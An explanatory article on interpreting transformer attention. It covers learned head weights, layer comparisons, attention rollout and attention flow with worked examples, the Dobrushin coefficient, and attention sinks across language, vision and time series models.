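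Averaging attention over all layers avoids having to pick one, but it treats every layer as equally important, which may be a poor assumption for forecasting models. *The Few Govern the Many* (2025) found that time series models still performed well after most of their layers were removed and the remaining ones were trained further. This suggests that an average over all layers may mostly reflect layers the task hardly needs, although the intact models may still have used those layers, since the further training could have shifted their function to the remaining ones. Attention maps are little help in identifying the important layers, because attention was about equally spread out in every layer of the twelve models examined.

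### Selecting heads

Choosing individual heads can work much better than averaging, provided that the choice is based on more than how their attention maps look. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows three heads of the language model Phi-3.5-mini as the model answers a question about an American football match. One head attends to "27", "21" and "25", the field goal distances that appear in the answer. The other two attend to apparently unrelated parts of the match report. Averaging over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

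Instead of choosing heads by eye, Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of a piece of text $s$ is then

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a^{(\ell,h)}(s),$$

where $a^{(\ell,h)}(s)$ is the head's total weight on $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To fit the coefficients, they hide random sets of tokens from the model, each token with a probability of one half, and record how the probability of the original answer changes. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. The coefficients start out equal, which makes the method identical to plain averaging before any training.

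On new examples, the learned scores predicted the effects of hiding text better than the plain average did for all three language models tested. The average did reasonably well for some models but badly for Phi-3.5-mini, so it can work on one model and fail on another. The coefficients worked about as well when the training examples came from a general dataset as when they came from the task itself. Attention weights therefore contain information about what the model depends on, but learning which heads to rely on required 64,000 runs with hidden tokens.

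No single depth stood out across the models. The largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were in the middle layers, while those for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B were spread more evenly. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablated heads one at a time and concluded that many heads together move information from the image to the text, so a map of one head would show only part of the process.

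Picking heads by eye can also turn up a sensible-looking map by chance. Suppose a model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head independently gives its largest weight to a random token in a bulletin of 100 tokens. The chance that at least one of the 144 heads gives its largest weight to "heatwave" is $1 - 0.99^{144}$, or about 76 percent. A researcher who looks through all the heads for a sensible map to publish will often find one, even if the model has learned nothing about heat. Choosing the heads on one set of examples and showing their maps on another would guard against this.

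### Which layers find the evidence

Researchers can compare layers directly when a dataset marks the part of the input that contains the answer. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Magnifying What Matters* with four vision-language models that answer questions about passages of text in an image. The datasets mark which words support each answer, so the researchers knew which image patches contained the evidence. They took the attention from the last token of the question to every patch, averaged it over heads and then over a range of layers, and ranked the patches by the result.

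Their measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), comes from research on search engines. Each evidence patch adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$ to a total, where $r$ is its rank, and the score is that total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. If the only two evidence patches rank first and third, the score is $(1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63)$, or 0.92. Each entry below gives the mean score over 100 examples for the early half of the layers, the late half and all layers, in that order.

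| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | NewsQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.439 / **0.606** / 0.535 | 0.428 / **0.540** / 0.507 | 0.264 / **0.469** / 0.396 | 0.634 / **0.709** / 0.689 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.392 / **0.454** / 0.435 | 0.402 / **0.466** / 0.440 | 0.264 / **0.412** / 0.359 | 0.609 / **0.643** / 0.629 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.455 / **0.468** / 0.460 | 0.417 / **0.434** / 0.424 | 0.263 / **0.290** / 0.274 | 0.610 / **0.636** / 0.620 |
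| Glyph | 0.497 / **0.555** / 0.520 | 0.415 / **0.441** / 0.422 | 0.260 / **0.317** / 0.277 | 0.612 / **0.645** / 0.621 |

The late half scored highest in all 16 combinations, and adding the early half always made the ranking worse. The late half's advantage over the early half varied a lot. It was 0.205 for Qwen3-VL-8B on NewsQA but 0.013 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking on Natural Questions, a difference that would mean little on its own with 100 examples.

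The scores can be compared within a dataset but not between datasets. In the early layers, evidence patches received about the same attention as other patches, yet the early half of the network still scores above 0.6 on HotpotQA. Much of that score evidently doesn't depend on an ability to find the evidence, so a score of 0.64 on that dataset is less impressive than it looks. The comparison is also between halves of the network, so it doesn't show that the last layer is the best.

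These results don't necessarily conflict with the verb experiment, where the first layer did best, because the two studies measured different things. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with the effect of changing a word, while Zeng and colleagues compared it with the location of the answer, which a model can find without using it.

When the models answered wrongly, their attention to the evidence still rose sharply in the middle and late layers, almost as much as when they answered correctly. The researchers then redrew the pages with the evidence at 1.5 times the font size and put 1,000 HotpotQA questions to Qwen3-VL-8B again. The share of correct answers rose from 31.5 to 47.9 percent, as 21.9 percent of all answers changed from wrong to right and 5.5 percent from right to wrong. The model had often attended strongly to the right words without using them, perhaps because it couldn't read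 them well at the original size.

Late-layer attention is still useful for finding what to enlarge. When Zeng and colleagues used the model's own attention to choose which words to enlarge, Qwen3-VL-8B's score for overlap with the correct answers on HotpotQA rose from 39.7 to 46.9. Enlarging random patches raised it only to 41.8. The choice of words clearly mattered, but the gain came from a second run on a different image, so it doesn't show what the model used in the first run.

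HotpotQA draws its questions from Wikipedia, so a model may attend to the evidence and still answer correctly from what it learned in training. Deleting the evidence from the page would test this.

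## How does attention rollout trace attention back to the inputs?

Deep layers mix information from different tokens, so attention rollout traces the attention weights back through the layers to estimate how much of each input token has reached a given position. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it in 2020, in the same paper as the verb experiment, along with a more computationally intensive alternative called attention flow. Both methods use only the attention weights, so they need no gradients or extra runs of the model.

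### The calculation

For a model with $L$ layers, rollout takes four steps:

1. In each layer $\ell$, average the attention weights over the heads. This gives a square matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ in which row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position.
2. Mix this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: $\tilde A^{(\ell)} = 0.5A^{(\ell)} + 0.5I$.
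3. Multiply the mixed matrices from the first layer to the last, placing each later layer on the left: $R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)} \tilde A^{(1)}$.
4. Read the row of $R$ that belongs to the position feeding the prediction. Its entries are the rollout weights of the input tokens, and they sum to 1.

The identity matrix represents the residual connection. If a layer only added an attention-weighted average of its input vectors $V$ to those same vectors, its output would be $V + AV = (A + I)V$. Each row of $A + I$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix.

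Attention rollout traces attention back to the inputs by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together. Many paths lead from the output position to a given input token, each passing through one position per layer. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path, then adds the products for all paths that end at the same token. This treats each weight as the fraction of content that one position passes to another.

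Some models average all their positions before predicting, so one has to average the rows of $R$ instead of reading a single row. Cross-attention is harder to handle. When a time series attends to a text, the attention matrix has one row per time step and one column per word, so no identity matrix has the same shape. The original method therefore suits models that put all their tokens in one sequence.

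### A forecast from history, weather and text

Suppose a two-layer model has one token for past electricity demand, one for weather and one for a news text, and makes its forecast from the history position. In the order history, weather, text, the head-averaged weights in layer 1 are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the history row in layer 2 is $(0.2, 0.1, 0.7)$. Mixing with the identity turns these into

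$$\tilde A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.15 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.85 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad (0.60,\ 0.05,\ 0.35).$$

Three paths lead from the forecast to the text, through the history, weather and text positions of the middle layer. The rollout weight of the text is their sum:

$$0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.35 \times 0.90 = 0.3475.$$

Other ways of summarising the same weights give quite different answers.

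| Summary | History | Weather | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average of the two layers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Product without residuals | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Rollout | 0.5025 | 0.15 | 0.3475 |

The text ranks first in the last layer and in the plain product, ties with history in the average, and comes second in rollout. Depending on the method, a researcher could report that the same model's forecast draws mostly on the text or mostly on past demand. Rollout is easier to justify because it allows for the content that the history position keeps, but that justification depends on how much the position keeps.

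### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the same mixed weights as pipe capacities. For each input token, it calculates the maximum flow, which is the most that could pass between the output position and that token without exceeding any capacity. The smallest weight on a path, rather than the product of all its weights, limits how much the path can carry.

In the example, the three paths to the text can carry 0.05, 0.05 and 0.35, so its attention flow is 0.45. History gets 0.70 and weather 0.25. The three values add up to 1.40 because each is calculated separately, using the full capacity of the network. With more layers, different paths can share a connection, so adding up their capacities no longer works and a maximum-flow algorithm is needed.

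For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema put the cost of rollout at the order of $dn^2$ and that of attention flow at $d^2n^4$. Doubling the number of tokens thus makes rollout about 4 times as expensive and attention flow about 16 times. (The rollout figure holds for a single output row. Multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes on the order of $dn^3$ steps.)

In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) suggest shrinking the network by skipping or merging layers, or by grouping tokens such as the pieces of one word. They also extend attention flow to models with a causal mask and to cross-attention, with a correction for position. This extension would suit a forecasting model in which the time series attends to a separate text. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found running times comparable to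 those of other explanation methods in practice, but they still name the growing computation for long inputs as their main limitation.

Attention flow also attracted interest because of a possible link to Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible joining order. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flows are Shapley values if the players are the tokens of one layer, but that rollout weights cannot be Shapley values.

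Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger and colleagues give a counterexample in which two tokens can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone can use all of that capacity, so adding the other does not increase the total flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add that a network can have many different maximum flows. In this example, one maximum flow assigns the whole 0.5 to the first token and another splits it evenly, so a single run of the algorithm does not determine the tokens' scores.

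Both groups of critics propose fixes. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that singles out one solution. Metzger and colleagues calculate a separate flow for each token and define the payoff as the sum of these flows. They acknowledge that this makes the result a Shapley value almost by definition. In every version, though, the payoff is an amount of attention flow, so dividing it fairly does not necessarily divide credit for the forecast fairly.

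### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on the six-layer verb model, which chose correctly between singular and plural 96 percent of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of replacing each word, as they had done for raw attention. Each entry is an average rank correlation. Rollout and flow trace attention from the layer shown down to the input.

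| Layer | Rollout, replacing words | Flow, replacing words | Rollout, gradients | Flow, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout from the last layer scores 0.71 on the replacement test, while raw attention in that layer scores 0.29. This result was used to argue for rollout. However, raw attention in the first layer already scores 0.69 on the same test, and it scores 0.53 against gradients, where rollout scores 0.54. For this model, rollout therefore hardly improves on the best raw attention map.

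In layer 1, the first row of the table, the correlation falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout, even though both rank the words in the same order. Rollout at this layer only averages raw attention with the identity matrix, which halves the weight on every word and adds 0.5 to the marker that feeds the prediction. The drop apparently comes from the marker's change in rank, so the scores depend a good deal on whether the marker counts as an input.

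None of the methods did well on DistilBERT, the sentiment classifier. Over 100 sentences, the correlation with gradients from the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how BERT fills in a missing pronoun. For "The author talked to Sara about [his or her] book", rollout and flow both gave more weight to the person who matched the pronoun BERT chose. For "Mary convinced John of [his or her] love", only flow did. Two examples are too few to show which method is better.

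### Later comparisons

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran a larger test on text classifiers. They ranked the tokens with each method, masked the top 10 to 90 percent in steps of 10, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means the method found tokens the prediction depends on.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 |
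| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, and attention flow did better on four. When the researchers instead masked the lowest-ranked tokens, which should barely affect the prediction, rollout did worse than raw attention on every dataset except IMDB. Tracing attention back to the inputs can evidently make a map less faithful.

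Results for images are mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) deleted parts of images in the order rollout ranked them and measured how quickly a small vision transformer's confidence fell. Rollout scored 0.221 and a random order scored 0.480 (lower is better), which is good evidence that rollout found regions the model's predictions depended on. On a second dataset, MVTec AD, rollout did better than attention from the final layer but worse than RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records the model's output.

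*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rollout maps for a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, were very stable but nearly flat. Rollout scored −0.023 and −0.120 on two measures of faithfulness, so patches with more rollout weight did not matter more. The first score is weak evidence about rollout in particular, because scores on that measure were close to zero across the study.

### What rollout leaves out

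Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, describe rollout as a simplification of the model that keeps the attention weights, represents residual connections by identity matrices and ignores everything else. That leaves out:

- **Values, output projections, normalisation and feed-forward layers.** Every attention map omits these, so rollout too can give a large weight to a token that contributes little.
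- **Sign.** Rollout weights are never negative, so a text that lowers the forecast looks the same as one that raises it.
- **The target.** All outputs computed from one position share one map, whether they are the median and the 90th percentile of demand or the classes "cat" and "dog".

Attention rollout doesn't use the value matrix or the output projection, so it can't detect near-zero weights in either. Current teaching material sometimes overstates what rollout can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as an answer to the criticism that high attention does not mean high influence, and explains the criticism with a token that gets high attention but passes through a path of almost zero weight. Rollout would miss this if the near-zero weights were in either of those matrices.

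Rollout doesn't target a particular class, which matters most when an input contains evidence for more than one answer. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed image patches one by one, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and used the difference between the two resulting curves to measure faithfulness. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a particular class score back through the network, scored 0.34. On VOC images that contained two classes, rollout fell to 0.15 while relevance propagation rose to 0.40. A rollout map of a picture with two objects doesn't show which patches belong to which object. Variants that weight the attention by gradients try to add this information.

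### Why one half?

The derivation of $0.5A + 0.5I$ assumes that attention adds as much to a position as the position already holds. A standard transformer adds the two vectors without weighting either, as *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) explains, but their shares of the sum depend on their lengths. If the attention output is a tenth as long as the vector it is added to, one eleventh would be a more natural share for it than one half. The right share can also differ between layers, positions and inputs. One half is even harder to justify for the newer models that the same paper describes, which replace the fixed residual sum with learned weights over earlier layers.

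The choice can decide which input comes first. In the three-token example, let attention have share $a$ and the residual connection $1 - a$. The weights from the history position are then

$$\text{text: } 0.8a - 0.21a^2, \qquad \text{history: } 1 - 1.2a + 0.41a^2.$$

As $a$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, history's share falls from 0.78 to 0.30 and the text's rises from 0.15 to 0.51. The text has the larger share once $a$ exceeds about 0.62, so a reader who doesn't know the true value of $a$ can't tell from the attention weights which of the two contributed more.

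*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives an extreme case in which two tokens each put all their attention on the other. Their attention patterns are as different as possible, but averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix gives both tokens the row $(0.5, 0.5)$, which removes the difference. Mixing the two matrices in unequal parts would preserve some of it.

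Over many layers, equal mixing also erases much of a position's own content. If attention in a 12-layer model were perfectly even over 58 tokens, rollout would attribute 1.7 percent of each position's content to its own token. Brunner and colleagues measured a median of 10.7 percent in a 12-layer BERT with passages of about that length. The comparison is rough because real attention is less even and because their measure, which is based on gradients, takes in the whole network.

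### When all the rows look alike

As layers accumulate, the rows of a rollout matrix can become nearly identical. The map then looks almost the same whichever position one asks about. In a model with one position for each hour of tomorrow's demand, for example, the map for 3 a.m. would match the map for 6 p.m. Biccari and colleagues studied this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which comes from the theory of Markov chains. For a matrix $R$ whose rows each sum to 1,

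$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}| .$$

The coefficient is the share of weight that must be moved to turn one row into another, measured for the two rows that differ most. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no weight in common. In layer 1 of the three-token example, the text row differs most from the others, and the coefficient is 0.7. Mixing with the identity raises it to 0.85.

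Biccari and colleagues compare $R$ with a matrix $\Pi$ in which every row equals the average row of $R$. For $n$ tokens, they show that

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij} - \Pi_{ij}| \;\le\; 2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,\kappa(R).$$

When the coefficient is small, the average row therefore describes the whole rollout matrix almost completely. The weights in that row can still be uneven, because the coefficient is 0 both when every row spreads its weight equally and when every row puts all its weight on the first token. With a causal mask, the first position always has a rollout weight of 1 on itself, so the rows can become alike only if all the weight moves to the first token.

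Depth tends to make the coefficient small, because mixing and multiplying limit it to

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1 + \kappa(A^{(\ell)})}{2}.$$

If no layer's attention matrix has a coefficient above 0.7, for instance, each layer contributes a factor of at most 0.85, and the coefficient after 20 layers is at most 0.04. The bound doesn't guarantee a decline in every model, since the factors could get closer and closer to 1. It can also be far too high. Rola worked out exactly when each layer's factor is accurate and found that it nearly always was in the image model DINOv2 when he excluded special tokens that correspond to no image patch. The bound on the whole product was still 5 to 30 times the actual coefficient, mainly because multiplying the matrices usually makes their rows alike faster than the product of the factors shrinks.

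### Predicting age

Biccari and colleagues tested this on transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, each with its own token. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers on data from 12,744 people, three times for each depth, and averaged the rollout matrices over a test set of 1,594 people. The table shows results for some of these depths. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in age that the model accounts for, and the last column is the coefficient that perfectly even attention would produce, exactly $2^{-L}$.

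| Layers | $R^2$ | Measured coefficient | Coefficient with even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.687 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.692 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.686 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.689 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

By 11 layers, the rollout rows of any two measurements differ by less than 0.1% of their weight. The models predict about equally well at every depth, with a typical error of about six years, so the map loses detail without the predictions getting worse. The measured coefficients are also less than twice those for even attention, so most of the decline seems to come from averaging with the identity at every layer. The decline would probably appear in an untrained model too, but Biccari and colleagues did not measure the coefficient in one.

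A model can keep its tokens distinct even when its rollout rows are nearly identical. Rola found a coefficient of 0.0022 for the 24-layer version of DINOv2, averaged over 512 images, so according to rollout, every patch should end up with almost the same mixture of the image. But people use the model's patch vectors to outline objects and estimate depth, which would be impossible if the patches had become interchangeable. Something that rollout omits or misrepresents must keep them distinct, such as the value projections, the feed-forward layers, or the residual connections, whose strength DINOv2 learns instead of fixing at one half.

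The average row can still carry information about the model, and Biccari and colleagues use it to rank the measurements. They compared trained models with models that had random weights. Making the average row even would require moving about 7 or 8 percent of the weight in the trained models and about 1 percent in the random ones. Training therefore changed the ranking. In an 11-layer model, albumin and LDL cholesterol, both familiar health markers, came near the top. The researchers treat this only as a plausibility check.

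They also compared the ranking with approximate SHAP values, which apply the idea of Shapley values to the prediction itself. The two methods shared an average of 3 to 4.7 of their top six measurements, depending on depth, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. But across all 72 measurements, the rank correlation was close to zero. Noise between training runs can't fully explain this, because rollout rankings from different runs correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80. Rollout may therefore have identified some measurements that matter for the prediction, but below the top few, its order was almost unrelated to the SHAP order. Biccari and colleagues do not present rollout weights as causal effects, and they did not remove the top-ranked measurements to see whether the predicted ages would change.

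## Why do early tokens receive so much attention?

The earnings model of Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert gives extra weight to the early career years, perhaps partly because they come first in the sequence. Transformers with a causal mask often favour the first tokens whatever they contain.

Two mechanisms can concentrate attention on early tokens. In one, many heads within a single layer put most of their weight on the same token, called an attention sink. In the other, the causal mask lets content pass only from earlier positions to later ones, so methods that multiply attention matrices across layers, such as rollout, tend to move weight towards the start of the sequence as they include more layers.

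### Sinks and the softmax

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured a sink in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They ran it on 300 passages of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In the middle and late layers, positions in the second half of a passage gave the first token an average weight of 0.563. An equal share would have been about 0.03. (They left out the first half because early positions have few other tokens to attend to.)

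The usual explanation starts from the softmax, which makes each position's weights sum to 1. Suppose a head detects mentions of extreme weather and a bulletin contains none. The head must still distribute its weight, and spreading it over the bulletin would add irrelevant content to the output. But if one token has a value vector close to zero, the head can put its weight there and add almost nothing. This is the no-op account, named after the computing term for an instruction that does nothing.

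The value vectors fit this account in many language models. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that the first token's value vector was far shorter than those of later tokens in several models, and that replacing it with zeros hardly affected performance. If the sink's value is close to zero, the output of a head at position $i$ is approximately

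$$z_i \approx (1-\alpha_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde\alpha_{ij}\, v_j , \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{i,\text{sink}}} .$$

The head would have the weights $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ if the sink were absent, and the factor in front scales its whole output. With a weight of 0.9 on the sink, the head contributes a tenth of what it otherwise would. We can therefore infer from a large sink weight that the head is nearly switched off at that position, but we learn little about the sink token.

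The first token suits the role of attention sink because it is the only token that every position can attend to under a causal mask. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also carries no information about the rest of the input, so its content stays the same whatever follows. Many language models begin every input with the same marker, so the first token's vector is constant. A forecasting model without such a marker has real data in that position, such as the first year of someone's earnings, and a reader of its attention map could easily mistake a sink for an important year.

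### How a sink forms

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink in GPT-2 to three parts of the model that work together. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias $b$, to every query. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ therefore includes the term $b \cdot k_j$, which doesn't depend on $i$. Any token whose key points in the same direction as $b$ gets a higher score from every position.

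In GPT-2, the first token receives so much attention because of its position. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large entries, and the key matrices of later layers convert those entries into a key that lines up with the query bias.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed one part at a time and measured the average weight on the first position again.

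| Change to the model | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the unprocessed position vectors | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's own vector | 0.561 |
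| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the very large entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

Erasing the word in the first position barely changed the attention sink, but giving that word a different position vector nearly eliminated the sink. In this model, the sink depends on position and hardly at all on content.

The same explanation can't hold for every transformer, because many models have sinks without a query bias or without position vectors. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a single repeated word. GPT-2 kept its sink, but Llama 2 and Bloom, which use position only when computing attention scores, lost theirs entirely. Their attention became even, apart from a gradual decline with distance.

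Repetition has this effect because attention weights make no difference when all the value vectors are identical. Every position in Llama 2 or Bloom then ends up in the same state, so the first is indistinguishable from the rest. With ordinary text, the first position receives a single value vector, while later positions receive averages of several different ones. An average of $n$ unrelated vectors with equal variance has only $1/n$ of that variance, so the first position stands out even before training.

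*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces attention sinks to a difference in variance between positions that is already present in models with random weights. Training seems to build on this difference. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that the attention weight on the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers of a language model during training.

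 The researchers trained their own model for this and compared it with a second version that had a different attention design, described below.

### Does the sink carry useful information?

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, dispute the idea that heads with large sink weights are idle. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that also takes video and audio, and removed its heads one at a time. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 improved the results on two tests by a combined 1.36 points, but removing one with a score of 0.78 worsened them by 3.91, so the sink score evidently doesn't predict whether a head matters.

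Yoo and colleagues also set the largest entry of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the sink. Accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 65.8 to 61.3 percent. In a second model, accuracy on another set fell from 51.7 to 37.8 percent. They conclude that the sink's value vector acts as a shared bias, a "global signal" added to the output at every position.

Neither experiment rules out the no-op account. A head that gives the sink 78 percent of its weight on average may still be fully active at a few positions where it is essential. Removing the sink should do harm under the no-op account too, because the heads would have to put their surplus weight on tokens with real content. Turning the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector provides more direct support. It raised three scores, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

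The two accounts are also easier to reconcile than they seem. A constant added at every position can be useful, like the intercept in a regression, without containing any information about the particular input. Under a normal causal mask, the first token can't contain any information about later tokens.

Zhu and colleagues let the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer. Average accuracy on four sets of questions about images rose from 77.3 to 78.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 72.7 to 73.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. The first token then received less attention, even though it had become more informative, and tokens with content received more. So how much attention a sink token receives depends partly on what it contains.

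In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that sinks also adjust how much each head contributes and make some heads favour nearby tokens. But the researchers could suppress sinks without making the language model worse, so a model can evidently learn another way to do whatever sinks do.

### Sinks on image patches

Image encoders usually have no causal mask, so no patch has the first token's special position. Their attention sinks tend to fall on background patches or others with little relevant content. Unlike the first token of a text, these patches can attend to the whole image and collect information from it.

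There is some evidence that sink patches, which attract much of an image model's attention, store information about the whole image. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers added an extra token to an already trained image model to take over the role of these patches. A simple classifier that used only this token's vector recognised objects about as well as one that used the model's own summary token. If a weather model attends strongly to a patch of empty ocean, it could therefore be storing a summary of the whole map there, and the weather over that patch might hardly matter.

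When a language model processes an image, sinks that come from the image encoder carry a coarse summary of the scene, while those that form inside the language model carry something else, according to work that Yoo and colleagues review. A sink's size does not indicate what it carries. Zhang and colleagues found that image sinks contribute little to the output in some models and dominate it in others.

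Sinks can also be hard to identify. A rule developed for image sinks classified most tokens in the deeper layers of Qwen2.5-Omni as sinks, including patches that showed a helicopter when the question was whether one was visible. The sink is not always the first token, either. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, the first position received the most attention less than 0.1 percent of the time.

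Language models with an attention sink on the first token can also have others. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found more sinks that form in the middle layers, at about the depth where the first-token sink weakens. Feed-forward networks create these additional sinks by turning a token's vector towards the direction of the first-token sink.

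### Sinks in time series models

Sinks have been studied much less in forecasting models, but existing measurements give reason to doubt that they are always harmless. Chronos-Bolt, a forecasting model from Amazon, adds a special token to the patches of the series. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found that this token receives a lot of attention and also has a large value vector, so it changes the output considerably, contrary to the no-op account. The token made the model worse at reproducing periodic patterns, and masking it helped.

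Its successor, *Chronos-2* (2026), places a similar token between the past and future patches to serve as both a separator and an attention sink. An attention map of this model should therefore show a bright column in the middle of the sequence, where the forecast begins. Someone who mistook that column for a patch of data might conclude that the model concentrates on the latest observations.

*Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) adds four extra tokens, called registers, to a time series encoder. The model can store information about the whole series in these registers, so that each patch token can keep the details of its own part. The model discards the registers at the end.

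*FLUID* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2026) adds a gate to the attention calculation of a time series transformer, meant to remove excess attention to uninformative tokens. On data from machine bearings, the weight on the initial samples fell only from 0.255 to 0.249. Either the gate does little or those samples received their weight for some other reason, and the weights alone don't show which.

### Designs that reduce sinks

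One remedy is to let the weights sum to less than 1. The formulas that Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, compare include a softmax with an extra term in the denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir}) + \exp(c)} ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the usual score. In the simplest version, $c$ is 0, so the extra term is 1. In GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, each head learns its own $c$, known as a learned sink. Take two tokens that both match the query badly, with scores of −3. The ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. With $c = 0$, each gets about 0.045, and the remaining 0.91 goes to no token at all.

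The first token often still acts partly as a sink in models that have a learned sink. Bae and colleagues found that it still received substantial weight in such models. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the learned sink replaced the first token as the main sink in some heads but not in others. The learned sink did not consistently improve the model's predictions, so the developers left it out of their final design.

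Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the input, so a head can switch off without a sink. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Qiu and colleagues found that a separate gate for each head cut the weight on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. A gate shared by all heads cut it only to 30.1 percent, as one would expect if different heads need to switch off at different times. The second model in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also had a gate, and the weight on its first token stayed low throughout training.

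Fu, Song and colleagues take a third approach. Their formula subtracts the same amount from every attention weight and sets negative results to zero. Before training, that amount is an equal share of the total attention, so a head that spreads its attention evenly would have no output. Training then adjusts the amount.

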